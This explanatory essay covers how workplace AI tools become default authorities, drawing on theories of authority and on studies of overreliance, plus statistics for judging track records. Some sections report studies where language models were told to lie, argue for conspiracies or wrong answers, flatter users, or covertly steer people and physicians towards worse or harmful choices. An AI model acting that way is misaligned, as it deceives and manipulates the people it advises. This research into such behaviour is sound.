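# How trusted AI tools become default authorities in organisations, and how organisations govern them

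## Trust, reliance and authority at work

Organisations use AI tools to advise on decisions that their staff once made alone, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview, or which scan needs a second look. At first, many of these tools only supply a score, a ranking or a recommendation, and a person keeps the right to decide. But as staff find that the tool is usually right, they may check it less and build their working day around its output, until the recommendation is in effect the decision. The tool has then become a default authority, meaning that its output stands unless someone justifies departing from it.

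Whether it is a problem for an AI tool to become the default authority depends largely on the tool. If it makes better decisions than the people who used to do the job, following it is sensible, and an employer that made staff second-guess every output would spend more and get worse decisions. If the tool's decisions are worse, or have become worse, the organisation has handed decisions to a tool that nobody is checking. Telling these cases apart requires separating trust, reliance and authority, which people confuse in ordinary speech.

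A hypothetical insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and buys an AI assistant to read each one and recommend payment or refusal. The software never changes, but the insurer gradually changes how claims handlers use it. At first, handlers read the file and can open a side panel if they want to see the recommendation. Some months later, the insurer puts the recommendation on the form itself, with "pay" or "refuse" already filled in, and handlers can leave the answer or change it. Later still, the insurer lets handlers accept the answer with one click but requires those who change it to write down why, for a supervisor to read.

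### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a tool will perform well. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, with or without that belief. An insurer can measure reliance by counting how often its claims handlers accept a tool's recommendations, but that count doesn't measure how much they trust the tool.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on how people and machines work together, notes that people's trust in a system doesn't always match whether they follow it. Someone may think a system trustworthy and still decline its advice on a particular task, or may follow its output only because the organisation's procedures leave little choice. At the insurer, a handler who thinks the assistant is poor on water damage might leave its answer in place because changing it takes ten minutes she doesn't have.

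*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) gives an example of reliance without enthusiasm, from an interview with a crew member at a multinational chain where an automated system assigns people to work stations. After someone visits to check that the crew are following the system, the crew follow it for a while, then drift back to their own arrangements because they don't much like it. Their reliance rises and falls with the inspections while their opinion of the system stays the same, so a manager couldn't learn that opinion from compliance figures read just after a visit.

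Relying on a tool can improve or worsen results. *Overreliance* is accepting an output when one's own judgement, or a check, would have done better. *Calibration* is the match between how much people rely on a tool and how reliable it is on the task at hand. Suppose the insurer's assistant is right on 99 claims in 100. One handler accepts everything, while a colleague overrides ten claims in every hundred on instinct. At best, one of those overrides corrects a mistake and the other nine create new ones, so the handler who accepts everything makes fewer errors, despite looking lazier.

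### Where authority comes from

Authority concerns who has the right to decide and whom others are expected to follow. An employer can require staff to follow a tool they distrust. Staff can also trust a tool without being obliged to follow it, much as a driver may trust a weather forecast and set off anyway.

The classic account of authority comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) describes a "legal" form of authority in which people obey an impersonal body of rules. They obey the holder of an office because the rules put that person there, and only within the scope of the office. To obey in this sense is to treat a command as a reason to act, whatever one thinks of its merits. Weber distinguished authority from influence. Skill in discussion can give someone influence over others, but it does not by itself give them authority.

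By Weber's standard, the insurer's assistant has no authority while its advice is optional, no matter how often handlers follow it. The later rule changes this, although strictly speaking the authority belongs to the managers who wrote the rule. Yasseri and colleagues similarly argue that organisational rules can give authority to a machine's outputs without the machine holding authority as a human office-holder does, and that responsibility stays with the people who set up and run the arrangement.

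Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive who wrote on management in the 1930s, held that authority comes from the consent of individuals, according to the summary in *The Theory of Authority and Communication* (Isomura, 2021). In this theory, a communication has authority when the members of an organisation accept it, so an order that everyone ignores has no authority.

The political scientist Herbert Simon made a similar idea more exact. In *The Proverbs of Administration*, Simon (1946) held that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another's decision guide him "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision". For example, two handlers may both approve a refusal that the assistant recommended, one because she read the file and reached the same conclusion, the other because the assistant recommended it. Only the handler who skipped the file has accepted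 the assistant's authority, but the insurer records the same click for both.

Simon also thought that authority in real organisations is divided into zones by subject. A line officer who follows the accounting department's rules on requisitions is under its authority on that subject, whoever commands him. An AI tool can have authority over a zone in the same way. For example, it might determine the size of an insurance payment but have no bearing on whether the insurer investigates the claimant for fraud.

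*Authority Revisited* (1967) grants that the acceptance view explains how informal groups pick their leaders, but finds it incomprehensible that the lasting relationships of a formal organisation could depend on the will of subordinates. This is a fair objection when applied to bosses, who don't lose their position each time somebody ignores them, but it has much less force against an AI tool that staff are free to ignore. Such a tool has no office or rule behind it, so any standing it has rests on acceptance, rather like that of an informal leader. Once the employer writes a rule requiring staff to follow the tool or explain why they didn't, Weber's account fits better.

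People may follow a tool even when no rule requires it, and the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven offered possible reasons in 1959. They divided power over other people into five kinds, based on punishment, reward, a recognised position, personal identification and expertise. Expert power depends on *perceived* expertise, and the perception can be wrong. People who believe in a tool's expertise will also follow it when no one is watching, whereas rewards and punishments depend on observation, as the chain's inspectors discovered.

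An AI tool can become an authority because people perceive it as one, even when nobody has given it the right to decide. In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) draw on studies of prototype AI agents that would represent a person's wishes about future medical care. Participants were wary of agents that seemed to refine or reinterpret what they had said, because these agents came across as authorities rather than representatives. Sim and Choo write that authority in these settings "often emerged through perception rather than mandate".

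### Formal and real authority

The terms that best fit AI advice are formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, and real authority, effective control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. They come from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), which begins with familiar cases. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions send up.

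In the two economists' formal model, this happens mostly because the subordinate knows more than his boss. She can always reverse his decision, but she tends not to if he is much better informed and wants roughly what she wants, since overruling him in ignorance risks a worse choice. He then has real authority without formal authority. Nobody has broken a rule, and the boss is behaving sensibly given what she knows. But when she has too many decisions to make and too little time to learn about each, she endorses many projects that are not the best ones for her. Urgency has a similar effect. The economists also find a benefit in this arrangement, because a subordinate with real authority shows more initiative.

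A claims handler with a long queue is in much the same position as the overloaded boss. The parallel is imperfect because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, such as his career, and an AI claims assistant has no career. But whoever chose what the assistant optimises might have favoured low payouts over correct ones. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same economics to AI and argues that a system can gain real authority by framing the choice, proposing the options and presenting the trade-offs between them, while managers keep the formal sign-off.

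*The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article by the company executive Tony Bader, gives two everyday examples of AI tools shaping people's decisions. A recruiter reviews a shortlist that an AI tool drew up, and a procurement director sees suppliers in an order that an AI tool chose. Each signs the final decision, and the signature records who was accountable but not who shaped the choice. The article illustrates the mechanism but offers no measurements of how common it is.

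Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, propose that human approval in scientific work is substantive only when the person approving can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override the recommendation or escalate it. These conditions carry over easily to other work. A handler at the insurer who reviews a pre-filled form has the same formal rights as before, but if she has ninety seconds per claim and the file is three screens away, she meets few of these conditions.

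### Three roles for AI at work

Lee and colleagues studied how authority and responsibility become established around tools already in use. They interviewed 16 workers in the United States: six in healthcare, five in finance, and five in a group they label management, which covers scheduling, hiring, marketing and supply chains. Every participant had used the tool regularly for at least three months. Each interview lasted about an hour and a half and took place at the participant's workplace, where the participant showed the interviewer how they worked with the tool. The researchers then compared the sectors, asking who issued the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it to others and who bore the consequences when it failed, and identified three roles.

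| Role | Sector and tools | Where the decision sits | What falls to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Healthcare: diagnostic support, flagging of anomalies | With the clinician | Weighing the output and answering for the result |
| Arbiter | Finance: automated loan underwriting | With the system | Explaining the decision to the customer |
| Manager | Management: scheduling, hiring, allocation of resources | The system's output is the expected course of action | Following the output, or justifying a departure |

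The arbiter role is the most uncomfortable for workers. One banker said that customers who fail to get a loan are "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me". Two branch managers described customers who went bankrupt because of medical-insurance events or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had not accounted for these circumstances, and it gave them few ways to record an exception. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers remain answerable for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide those outcomes has moved to the system.

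A tool can be a "manager" because of its position in the flow of work, even if it doesn't issue orders. Two of the five people in the management group, a recruiting director and a marketing manager, used decision-support software, seemingly the same broad kind of tool as the physicians had. The two groups differed in what colleagues expected. Evaluating and overriding the output was part of ordinary professional practice for the physicians, while for the recruiting director the recommendation was the starting point, and "if you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team".

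The study is small, and each role turned up mainly in one sector, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of a role from that of, say, medicine's professional norms. They also spoke only to workers, not to the executives who chose the tools or the customers affected by the results. The roles are more useful as terms for describing workplaces than as evidence of how common each role is.

### The test for a default authority

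An assistant and a manager may both only make recommendations, so the form of their output doesn't distinguish them. Lee and colleagues distinguish them by who has to give reasons, and the same test identifies a default authority. A tool is a default authority if people can follow it without comment but must justify departing from it. It is still an adviser if weighing and rejecting its output is a normal part of the job. If staff have no practical way to depart from it, as with much of the loan underwriting, the tool has gone beyond being a default and makes the decision itself.

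The insurer's assistant fails the test while its advice is optional. The pre-filled form is a borderline case, because changing the answer takes effort but handlers don't have to explain the change. The assistant passes once the rule requires them to explain overrides in writing. If handlers override 5 per cent of its recommendations, they write 500 explanations a month. The other 9,500 claims need no explanation, including every claim where the assistant was wrong and no handler noticed. Yasseri and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical system that recommends who does which work. Its influence grows, even if its technical abilities don't change, when its recommendations turn from suggestions that staff can question into assignments that they must justify overriding.

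Organisations can hold people to a tool's output without a written rule. In the scheduling cases that Lee and colleagues studied, people followed the output because they were overseen and because some tasks depended on others. For the recruiting director and the marketing manager, the organisation's expectations were enough. The insurer's supervisors could get the same result with the pre-filled form by occasionally asking why someone had changed an answer, even though the procedures manual would still describe the assistant as advisory.

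A default authority can still be justified. Simon thought one of the main uses of authority is to give each decision to whoever can make it most expertly. For example, an officer, rather than each firefighter, chooses between a hose and an extinguisher. Also, in some jobs, uncoordinated departures from the default do harm even when each one has merit. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that ignoring the system's output "breaks everything for everyone else". But Bader thinks human oversight becomes ceremonial if managers must defend every departure from a recommendation.

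Much probably depends on what happens to a handler who overrides the assistant. If she only has to type one line, which someone then uses to correct the assistant, she loses a few seconds. If the insurer counts overrides against her at her annual review, she has a reason to stay quiet even when she is right. The assistant passes the test in both cases, whether its judgements of claims are excellent or poor.

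## How people come to see an AI tool as competent

People who follow an AI tool voluntarily usually believe it is good at the job, and they often form that belief before it has done any work for them. By the time the hypothetical insurer installs its claims assistant, a handler has sat through a demonstration, heard her manager's opinion and perhaps used a chatbot at home. In her first week she reads the assistant's explanations and notices how sure they sound. She may not find out whether its recommendations are right until much later, if at all.

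### Too much reliance and too little

Psychologists have long known that people sometimes overrate automated advice and sometimes underrate it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Researchers described it in the 1990s among pilots who used automated cockpit aids, and the term now covers chatbots too. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, describes the bias as occurring when a fluent recommendation discourages people from checking other evidence.

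Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may avoid it even when its forecasts are better than a person's. This is called *algorithm aversion*. By contrast, Logg and colleagues reported *algorithm appreciation* in 2019, in which people give an algorithm's advice considerable weight, sometimes more than they give human judgement. The effect was clearest among people who weren't experts in the subject.

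These findings conflict less than they seem to, because how people treat an algorithm depends on the task and on what they have seen it do. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, which surveys this research, lists several factors that affect whether people rely on an algorithm: how subjective the task is, whether they have seen the algorithm fail, how expert they are, and how much control they keep. Even a little control over an imperfect algorithm makes people more willing to use it. So the same handler might accept the assistant's estimate for a damaged roof but ignore its view on whether a claimant is lying, and one bad estimate could make her less willing to use it for either task.

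### Cues that come before any test

A new user has no results to go on, so she judges the tool by other signs, such as its fluency. A person who explains something clearly usually understands it. A language model writes clearly about nearly everything, including things it gets wrong, but readers still treat clear prose as a sign of knowledge. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as mistaking the form of language for its meaning.

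People can even form a better impression of an AI model when it is less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against it.

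People also judge competence by confidence. Lack and colleagues point to research on witnesses, in which people go by how sure a witness sounds even when the account contradicts itself. The same seems to hold for AI. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites a study of a search engine built on a language model, in which first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered users' trust and made them agree with the answers less often. This is a problem for an employer who wants a tool that admits doubt, because until people can see the results, such a tool will probably look less competent than one that bluffs.

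A sceptical user might challenge an AI tool's answer to see whether it holds firm. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, simulated this with 14 models and 32,340 replies to challenges such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65 per cent of replies and validated the user, for example with praise or an apology, in 85 per cent. More than half of the explicit apologies came with no change to the claim. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.2 abandoning its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent. A tool's firmness therefore depends a good deal on which model the employer bought, and users can't safely treat it as a sign that the answer is right.

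Many tools also show their reasoning. A chain of thought is the intermediate text that some models generate before their final answer. Generating it can improve the answer, but the text does not always match the process that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary or a label such as "evaluating". Lack and colleagues argue that this display makes the tool look like a mind thinking a problem through, and therefore like something suitable to defer to. They add that users must also think the tool knows more than they do, since most people have minds but are not asked to calculate a dosage. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, although the paper cites work in which showing an explanation raised trust even when its content was random.

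People care about the reasons an AI adviser gives, at least on personal questions. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. One adviser recommended the choice that the person's values favoured but gave reasons the person didn't share. Another gave reasons that matched the person's values but recommended the opposite choice. The third matched on both. When picking whom to ask, participants most often chose the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite choice, in 40 per cent of selections. That preference weakened once the adviser had a task to do, and the share who wanted no adviser rose from 12 per cent for a consultation to 38 per cent for letting it act on their behalf.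 Because these dilemmas have no correct answer, the experiment shows more about which adviser people find worth hearing than about which they think accurate.

An AI tool also gains standing by agreeing with its users. Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that when people ask for personal advice, AI models affirm their actions 49 per cent more often than human respondents do. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*, participants rated more sycophantic responses more highly and trusted them more.

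People also judge an AI tool by its reputation. Medical researchers spent years publishing comparisons under headings like "AI versus clinicians", and Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that only a tiny fraction of the studies claiming AI did better had a design that could support the claim. Many current models have earned their reputations on hard tasks, but a good general reputation doesn't show that a model can do a specific job. Someone who has heard that a model excels at mathematics, for example, may assume that it can also read a plumber's invoice.

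### From perceived competence to reliance

Yazan and colleagues tested whether a warmer or more personal manner makes people follow an assistant. The 407 participants read about a fictional city planning an automatic flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. All the assistants used the same prewritten arguments, but some added praise and emojis, some tied their explanations to the participant's job or hobbies, some did both, and some did neither.

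The plain assistant was the most persuasive, measured by how much participants' confidence in the experts changed. In every group, most participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and the assistant's manner made no detectable difference to that decision. Participants who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but neither warmth nor the personal touch worked by raising trust.

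Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant's competence less than other participants did, yet relied on it more. An employer therefore can't assume that staff who speak sceptically about a tool also check its output.

The reversals were not necessarily mistakes, because neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer. All four groups also heard the counterarguments from an AI, so some participants may have changed their minds because they found the arguments good, regardless of who made them.

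### What right and wrong answers teach people

The cues above matter less if experience soon corrects the impressions they create. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Each participant answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. The questions were hard enough that students scored about 49 per cent, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

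The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. It built a track record over the first four conversations, in which a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never learned it.

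| Experiment and adviser | The last question | Correct answers shown? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | One the participant had right and felt sure of | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | One the participant had right and felt sure of | No | 38% | – | 48% |
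| 4, AI | One the participant felt sure of, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | One the participant felt sure of, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, participants adjusted to the adviser's record. Without it, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right each time. In the third experiment, the rates were 48 per cent for the worse adviser and 38 per cent for the better one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

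Substantial overreliance remained even after participants received feedback. In the first experiment, participants had seen the unhelpful adviser fail on every question so far and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They still adopted its answer 61 per cent of the time when they were unsure of their own. The conversations didn't make them more accurate on the last question, which 51 per cent had right beforehand and 47 per cent afterwards.

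In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the last question, and participants had started out right, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The 67 per cent who followed the helpful adviser gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of, because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it. They had rightly learned from the first four questions that the adviser was reliable, but following it led them to a wrong answer on the fifth. How far four successes justify that much trust is a statistical question, and the answer depends on much more than the number of successes.

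Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in these models and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up from nothing. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before the AI adviser had any record, it won over 83 per cent of the participants who disagreed with it. By the end, after a perfect record, the figure was only 90 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In the third experiment, however, when people felt sure of their own answer, 67 per cent of those who had seen a helpful adviser's successes confirmed followed its advice, compared with 38 per cent of those who had seen no confirmation. Proven success may therefore add little unless people have to be persuaded to give up their own answer.

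People may revise their opinion of an AI tool's competence only occasionally, even when they are told whether its answers were correct. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who used AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been correct and estimated how likely it was to be correct in future. In 67.3 per cent of cases, the estimate did not change. The average change was about half what a standard statistical calculation would have produced, but when estimates did change, they changed by nearly the full amount. More surprising results were more likely to change them. Rounding could explain some of the unchanged estimates, since a person whose confidence falls from 80 to 79 may well report 80 again.

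### People and machines as advisers

The fourth experiment used adults recruited online instead of students, and the AI adviser was now GPT-5. Some participants were advised by another participant instead, who had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent.

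A good track record also helped the AI adviser more than it helped the human ones. On the last question, the helpful AI persuaded over 90 per cent of participants and the mixed one 55 per cent, while the two kinds of human adviser were about equally persuasive. Participants noticed that the helpful humans had seldom been wrong, but didn't rate them as more reliable for it. One likely reason is that the human advisers explained things badly. In 35 per cent of the conversations where they argued for a correct answer, they still made a false statement, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI did so in about 5 per cent.

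The AI advisers' advantage seems to have come more from their arguments than from the label "AI". The researchers never told participants what kind of adviser they had. About half of those with a human adviser guessed that it was an AI, and they were no more likely to be persuaded than the others. This is weak evidence, because the guesses were not assigned at random, but the third experiment also supports this explanation. In that experiment, some participants received only a one-line message, labelled as coming from an AI assistant, that stated an answer without giving reasons. It persuaded 17 per cent of them, compared with 42 per cent for a full conversation.

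Advisers that flattered the participant in their first message were more likely to succeed, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't say whether it caused the success. Yazan and colleagues assigned praise at random and found that a warm manner made a plain assistant less persuasive. Employers should be cautious about both results.

The experiments have other limits. Three of the four used undergraduates at one American university. Participants earned nothing for correct answers and had all five conversations in a single session. In the first experiment, the conversations lasted little more than a minute on average. A claims handler works with the same assistant for months and could lose their job over mistakes. The feedback in the experiments was also either perfect or absent, whereas at work it tends to be late and ambiguous. If a claimant never appeals a wrong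 refusal, for example, the handler gets no feedback on the mistake.

### Judging a tool without the answers

Some earlier research is more encouraging about whether people can judge an adviser without feedback. In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, described by Jones and colleagues, people guessed the dates of historical events and received advice as a date and a range. They could adapt to the quality of the advice without learning the true dates. They may have noticed absurd suggestions, such as 1450 for the US constitution, or ranges so wide that the adviser clearly didn't know the answer. A choice between two answers offers no such clues, and a language model can generate a long argument for an implausible answer.

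Pescetelli and Yeung found in 2021 that people also came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement is a useful sign of an adviser's accuracy if people are usually right themselves. Suppose a handler judges simple claims correctly 90 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. An assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time will agree with her on 86 claims in 100, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time will agree on only 58. She can tell them apart by counting disagreements. But if she is right only half the time, both assistants will agree with her on 50 claims in 100, so counting won't help. Jones and colleagues put their student participants in this position by choosing questions that each had answered wrongly half the time. An experienced handler should do better than those students on routine claims, but may not on unfamiliar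 kinds of claim.

In the second experiment, without any feedback, students gave way to a helpful adviser in 83 per cent of disagreements in the first four conversations and to an unhelpful one in 53 per cent, so they resisted many false arguments on subjects they felt sure about. They also correctly estimated that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often. Yet by the fifth conversation they followed both about equally. They had rejected particular answers without becoming warier of the adviser, perhaps because they weren't sure enough of their own answers to count each disagreement as the adviser's mistake.

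### Advisers with a hidden aim

People may also judge a tool's competence by how helpful it seems. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far that impression can mislead them. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 14 September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

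The 233 participants rated four options in everyday scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, then talked to an AI adviser and rated the options again. One option was best for the person in the scenario. The researchers set up one adviser to be neutral and helpful. They gave a second the secret aim of steering participants towards a worse option, scoring it 100 points if the participant ended up preferring a particular one, 50 for either of the other two and nothing for the best option. They gave a third the same aim and a set of established manipulation tactics.

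Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the published version, reports that the two misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times. The hidden aim was enough to produce this effect, and adding the manipulation tactics did not reliably increase it.

In the financial scenarios, 97.5 per cent of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87 per cent for the adviser with the hidden aim and 79 per cent for the one with added tactics. A manager who saw a satisfaction score of 87 per cent would be unlikely to withdraw the tool. Without any prompting, 13 per cent of those with the hidden-aim adviser and 29 per cent of those with the one with added tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in these scenarios. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10 per cent did.

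The choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money. Still, participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment had trouble with the same distinction even after seeing every correct answer. They knew that the unhelpful adviser was usually wrong, but thought it was about as likely to be making honest errors as following instructions to mislead them. Professional training may not help much. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), an AI steered physicians towards harmful decisions on anonymised cases. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one such decision, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI.

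## What a track record proves and what it leaves untested

A tool's track record is the history of its results that is known to its users. Biswas and colleagues found that people often keep the same opinion of a tool after seeing a new result, but a manager can work out what the results prove regardless of those opinions. What they prove depends on how many cases somebody checked, how they chose them and how they knew the right answers.

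### What 200 clean checks prove

Suppose staff at the hypothetical insurer pick 200 of the assistant's recommendations at random, work through the claim files themselves and find no errors. The assistant could still make errors, because a tool that is wrong on one claim in 500 would show no errors in 200 random checks about two times in three.

The check does limit how high the error rate can plausibly be. If the assistant is wrong on a share *p* of claims, the chance that one random claim is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random claims are all right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. By convention, statisticians look for the error rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

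(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the insurer checks 200 recommendations and finds no errors, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the overall error rate is below about 1.5 per cent. At any higher rate, the chance of finding no errors in 200 checks would be less than one in twenty. On 10,000 claims a month, that bound still allows up to about 150 wrong recommendations.

The result is much weaker for rare kinds of claim. If 2 per cent of claims are complex injury cases, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four of them. With *n* = 4, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 53 per cent on their error rate. An assistant that was wrong on half the injury claims and right on everything else would have an overall error rate of 1 per cent and pass the insurer's check about 13 per cent of the time.

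| Random checks, no errors found | Highest error rate at 95% confidence | Shortcut: 3 divided by the number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The shortcut works well when there are more than about 30 checks. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. Eypasch's team looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The results were still compatible with such an injury in as many as 4 in 1,000 operations for a large series, or 12 in 100 for a small one.

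These bounds are worst cases, so the insurer shouldn't treat 53 per cent as its best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use what they already know about a risk, because a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions later. If another insurer has tested the same assistant on thousands of similar injury claims, a much lower estimate is reasonable. But that estimate would rest on the other insurer's tests, since four checks add very little evidence.

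The calculation also assumes that staff set the number of checks in advance and that the cases are independent. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to software for detecting AI-written text, warns about both assumptions. At the insurer, staff would learn much less from 50 nearly identical claims after one hailstorm than from 50 unrelated claims. Staff who kept checking until they liked the result couldn't use the formula.

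### What an average can hide

More checks don't solve the problem if the insurer reports only the average. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that a medical imaging model was 89 per cent accurate for a subgroup of men with a high body mass index. But it identified only about 10 per cent of the men in that subgroup who had the condition, although that estimate is imprecise. The model could miss nearly all the men with the condition and still be right about most of the subgroup because few of the men had it.

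Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a model that has high overall accuracy but consistently misses a rare, aggressive type of cancer.

The average also depends on what people count. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of AI coding sessions, found that about 94 per cent of the checkable facts in the AI's responses were accurate. But a response can contain many statements, and 22 to 23 per cent of responses contained at least one inaccuracy. An insurer would likewise get a much higher accuracy rate by counting correct sentences in the assistant's claim summaries than by counting summaries without a mistake.

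### Acceptances and unreported errors

Random checks take staff time, but the insurer's software already counts how often handlers accept the assistant's recommendations. If they accept 95 per cent of them, a manager might report that the assistant is 95 per cent accurate. This confuses reliance with accuracy, because people can accept wrong answers almost as readily as right ones.

*EduPanel* (2026) built an AI judge for teaching videos, planted errors in some of its outputs and asked experts to review them. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs, so their stated opinions gave some indication of which outputs were wrong. But they often left their own ratings unchanged even when they recognised a problem. They revised 21 per cent of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right. A manager who saw only the revisions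 would have learned almost nothing about where the AI had made errors.

The insurer's original calculation assumes that staff recognise every error they meet. If they recognised only 44 per cent, as the experts did, 200 checks with no detected error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.4 per cent.

Rejections are hard to interpret too. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students reviewed AI writing suggestions, half of which had a deliberate flaw. They often rejected a flawed suggestion for the wrong reason, and in the data, these rejections counted the same as correct diagnoses of the flaw.

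A list of known errors has a different weakness, because people find errors only where they look. If the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may appeal, but if it wrongly pays one, the claimant has no reason to complain. If the insurer learns of errors only through appeals, its list will contain only wrong refusals. A manager could then shorten the list by making the assistant approve more claims, even if it made more mistakes overall.

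A review of AI tools that draft notes of dental and medical consultations, *For the record*, reports that omissions may be particularly difficult to catch. A clinician can correct a wrong dose in the draft, but to notice a missing allergy she has to remember that the patient mentioned it.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes staff can't find the evidence they need, however carefully they look, because an earlier decision prevented it from existing. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. Judges choose whom to release partly for reasons that the data may not contain, so a model that looks accurate on released defendants could be much worse on those they detain.

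D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved an applicant the AI would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. When the officer refused an applicant the AI would have approved, there was no repayment to check. The company could therefore test the AI's additional refusals but not its additional approvals, which were the ones that mattered if it wanted to extend credit to more people.

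Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. They start with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. They then use the model to choose which of these defendants to detain, until the release rate falls to that of a stricter judge. If the remaining defendants fail to appear less often than those the stricter judge released, the model's selections were better than that judge's. The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases.

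A slightly different question is whether AI assistance improves people's decisions, which a randomised trial can test. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which some human decisions are chosen at random to have AI assistance. Suppose a lender puts 1,000 applicants in each group, and officers approve 600 in both. Of those borrowers, 60 default in the group without AI and 40 in the group with it. Because the lender assigned applicants at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would default if they got a loan. The officers with AI must therefore have refused about 20 more of these people, and about 20 fewer who would have repaid. The lender can work this out without knowing which refused applicants would have repaid.

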